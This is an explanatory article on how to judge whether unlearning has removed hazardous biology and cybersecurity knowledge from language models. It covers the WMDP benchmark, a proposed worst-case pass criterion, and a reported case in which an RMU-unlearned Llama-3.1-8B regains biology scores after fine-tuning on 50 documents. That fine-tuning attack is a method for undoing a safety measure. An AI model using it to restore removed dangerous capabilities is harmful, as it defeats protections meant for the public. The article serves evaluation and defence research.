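Companies now use tests closer to practical work when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for instance, included finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the UK AI Security Institute's audit included practical security challenges. But multiple-choice tests still have some influence. Epifantsev and colleagues note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks draw partly on benchmark results.

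The difference between facts and practical ability also affects what developers should try to remove. Proud and Fram note that dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity requires many steps in sequence. They suggest disrupting a model's ability to connect those steps might do less harm than deleting individual facts, many of which have legitimate uses. They have not tested this, and a four-option multiple-choice test could not show whether it worked, because a model could keep every fact and still be unable to carry out the sequence.

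### A limit on the worst score

Proud and Fram propose a criterion that covers several of these problems at once. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the weights after the developer's edit. The edit succeeds if

loss of useful ability from θ₀ to θ ≤ ε

max over a and f of M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ

The first line limits collateral damage. In the second line, a is an attack, such as fine-tuning, that stays within a stated budget, and f is a question format. M_f is the model's score on the unwanted ability in that format, and cast converts the weights to the precision that people will use. The developer chooses the limits ε and τ. The second line takes the highest score over all attacks and formats, so a model that does badly in one format still fails if it does well in another.

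If the developer allows a score of up to 35% on WMDP biology and a loss of up to 10 points in any neighbouring subject, the Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU fails both parts of the criterion. Its biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4% after fine-tuning on the 50 documents, and it had lost roughly 24 points in computer security. The model would pass if judged only by its biology score before fine-tuning and its small loss on MMLU.

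Scores from different question formats need a common scale before a single limit can apply to all of them. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on written answers. One solution is to correct for guessing, as the recovery rate does, by setting 0 at the score expected from guessing and 1 at the original model's score. On this scale, the RMU model's biology score would be 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after.

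The criterion does not distinguish between fine-tuning that reveals old knowledge and fine-tuning that teaches it again, so a model can fail even if its knowledge was gone. A pass is evidence only about the attacks and formats that the tester tried. None of the methods that Proud and Fram tested met all their requirements. They worked with harmless facts and Perl in models of up to 8 billion weights, and have not applied the criterion to WMDP.

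### The value of a cheap public test

WMDP is still useful despite these problems. Anyone with a suitable computer can run it by reading off one letter per question, while a laboratory trial needs facilities, supervision and many volunteers. The answers are also safe enough to publish, so researchers can check one another's work and compare methods on the same questions. A test built from truly dangerous material would have to stay secret. It might also add little, since RMU had about the same effect on Li and colleagues' unpublished questions as on the public ones.

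Large changes in the score are also much easier to interpret than small differences near 25%. A model that had forgotten everything dangerous could still score about 37% in cybersecurity by answering the harmless questions correctly, and a model that had never seen the hazardous biology scored about 40%. Both figures are far below the 69.4% that the RMU model reached in biology after fine-tuning on 50 documents. WMDP is therefore a good and very easy way to show that unlearning has failed.

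Some of WMDP's weaknesses would also be easy to fix. Testers could drop the harmless questions and those that a model can answer by elimination, and ask the rest in several formats. They could also report scores on the neighbouring MMLU subjects separately, which requires no new questions.
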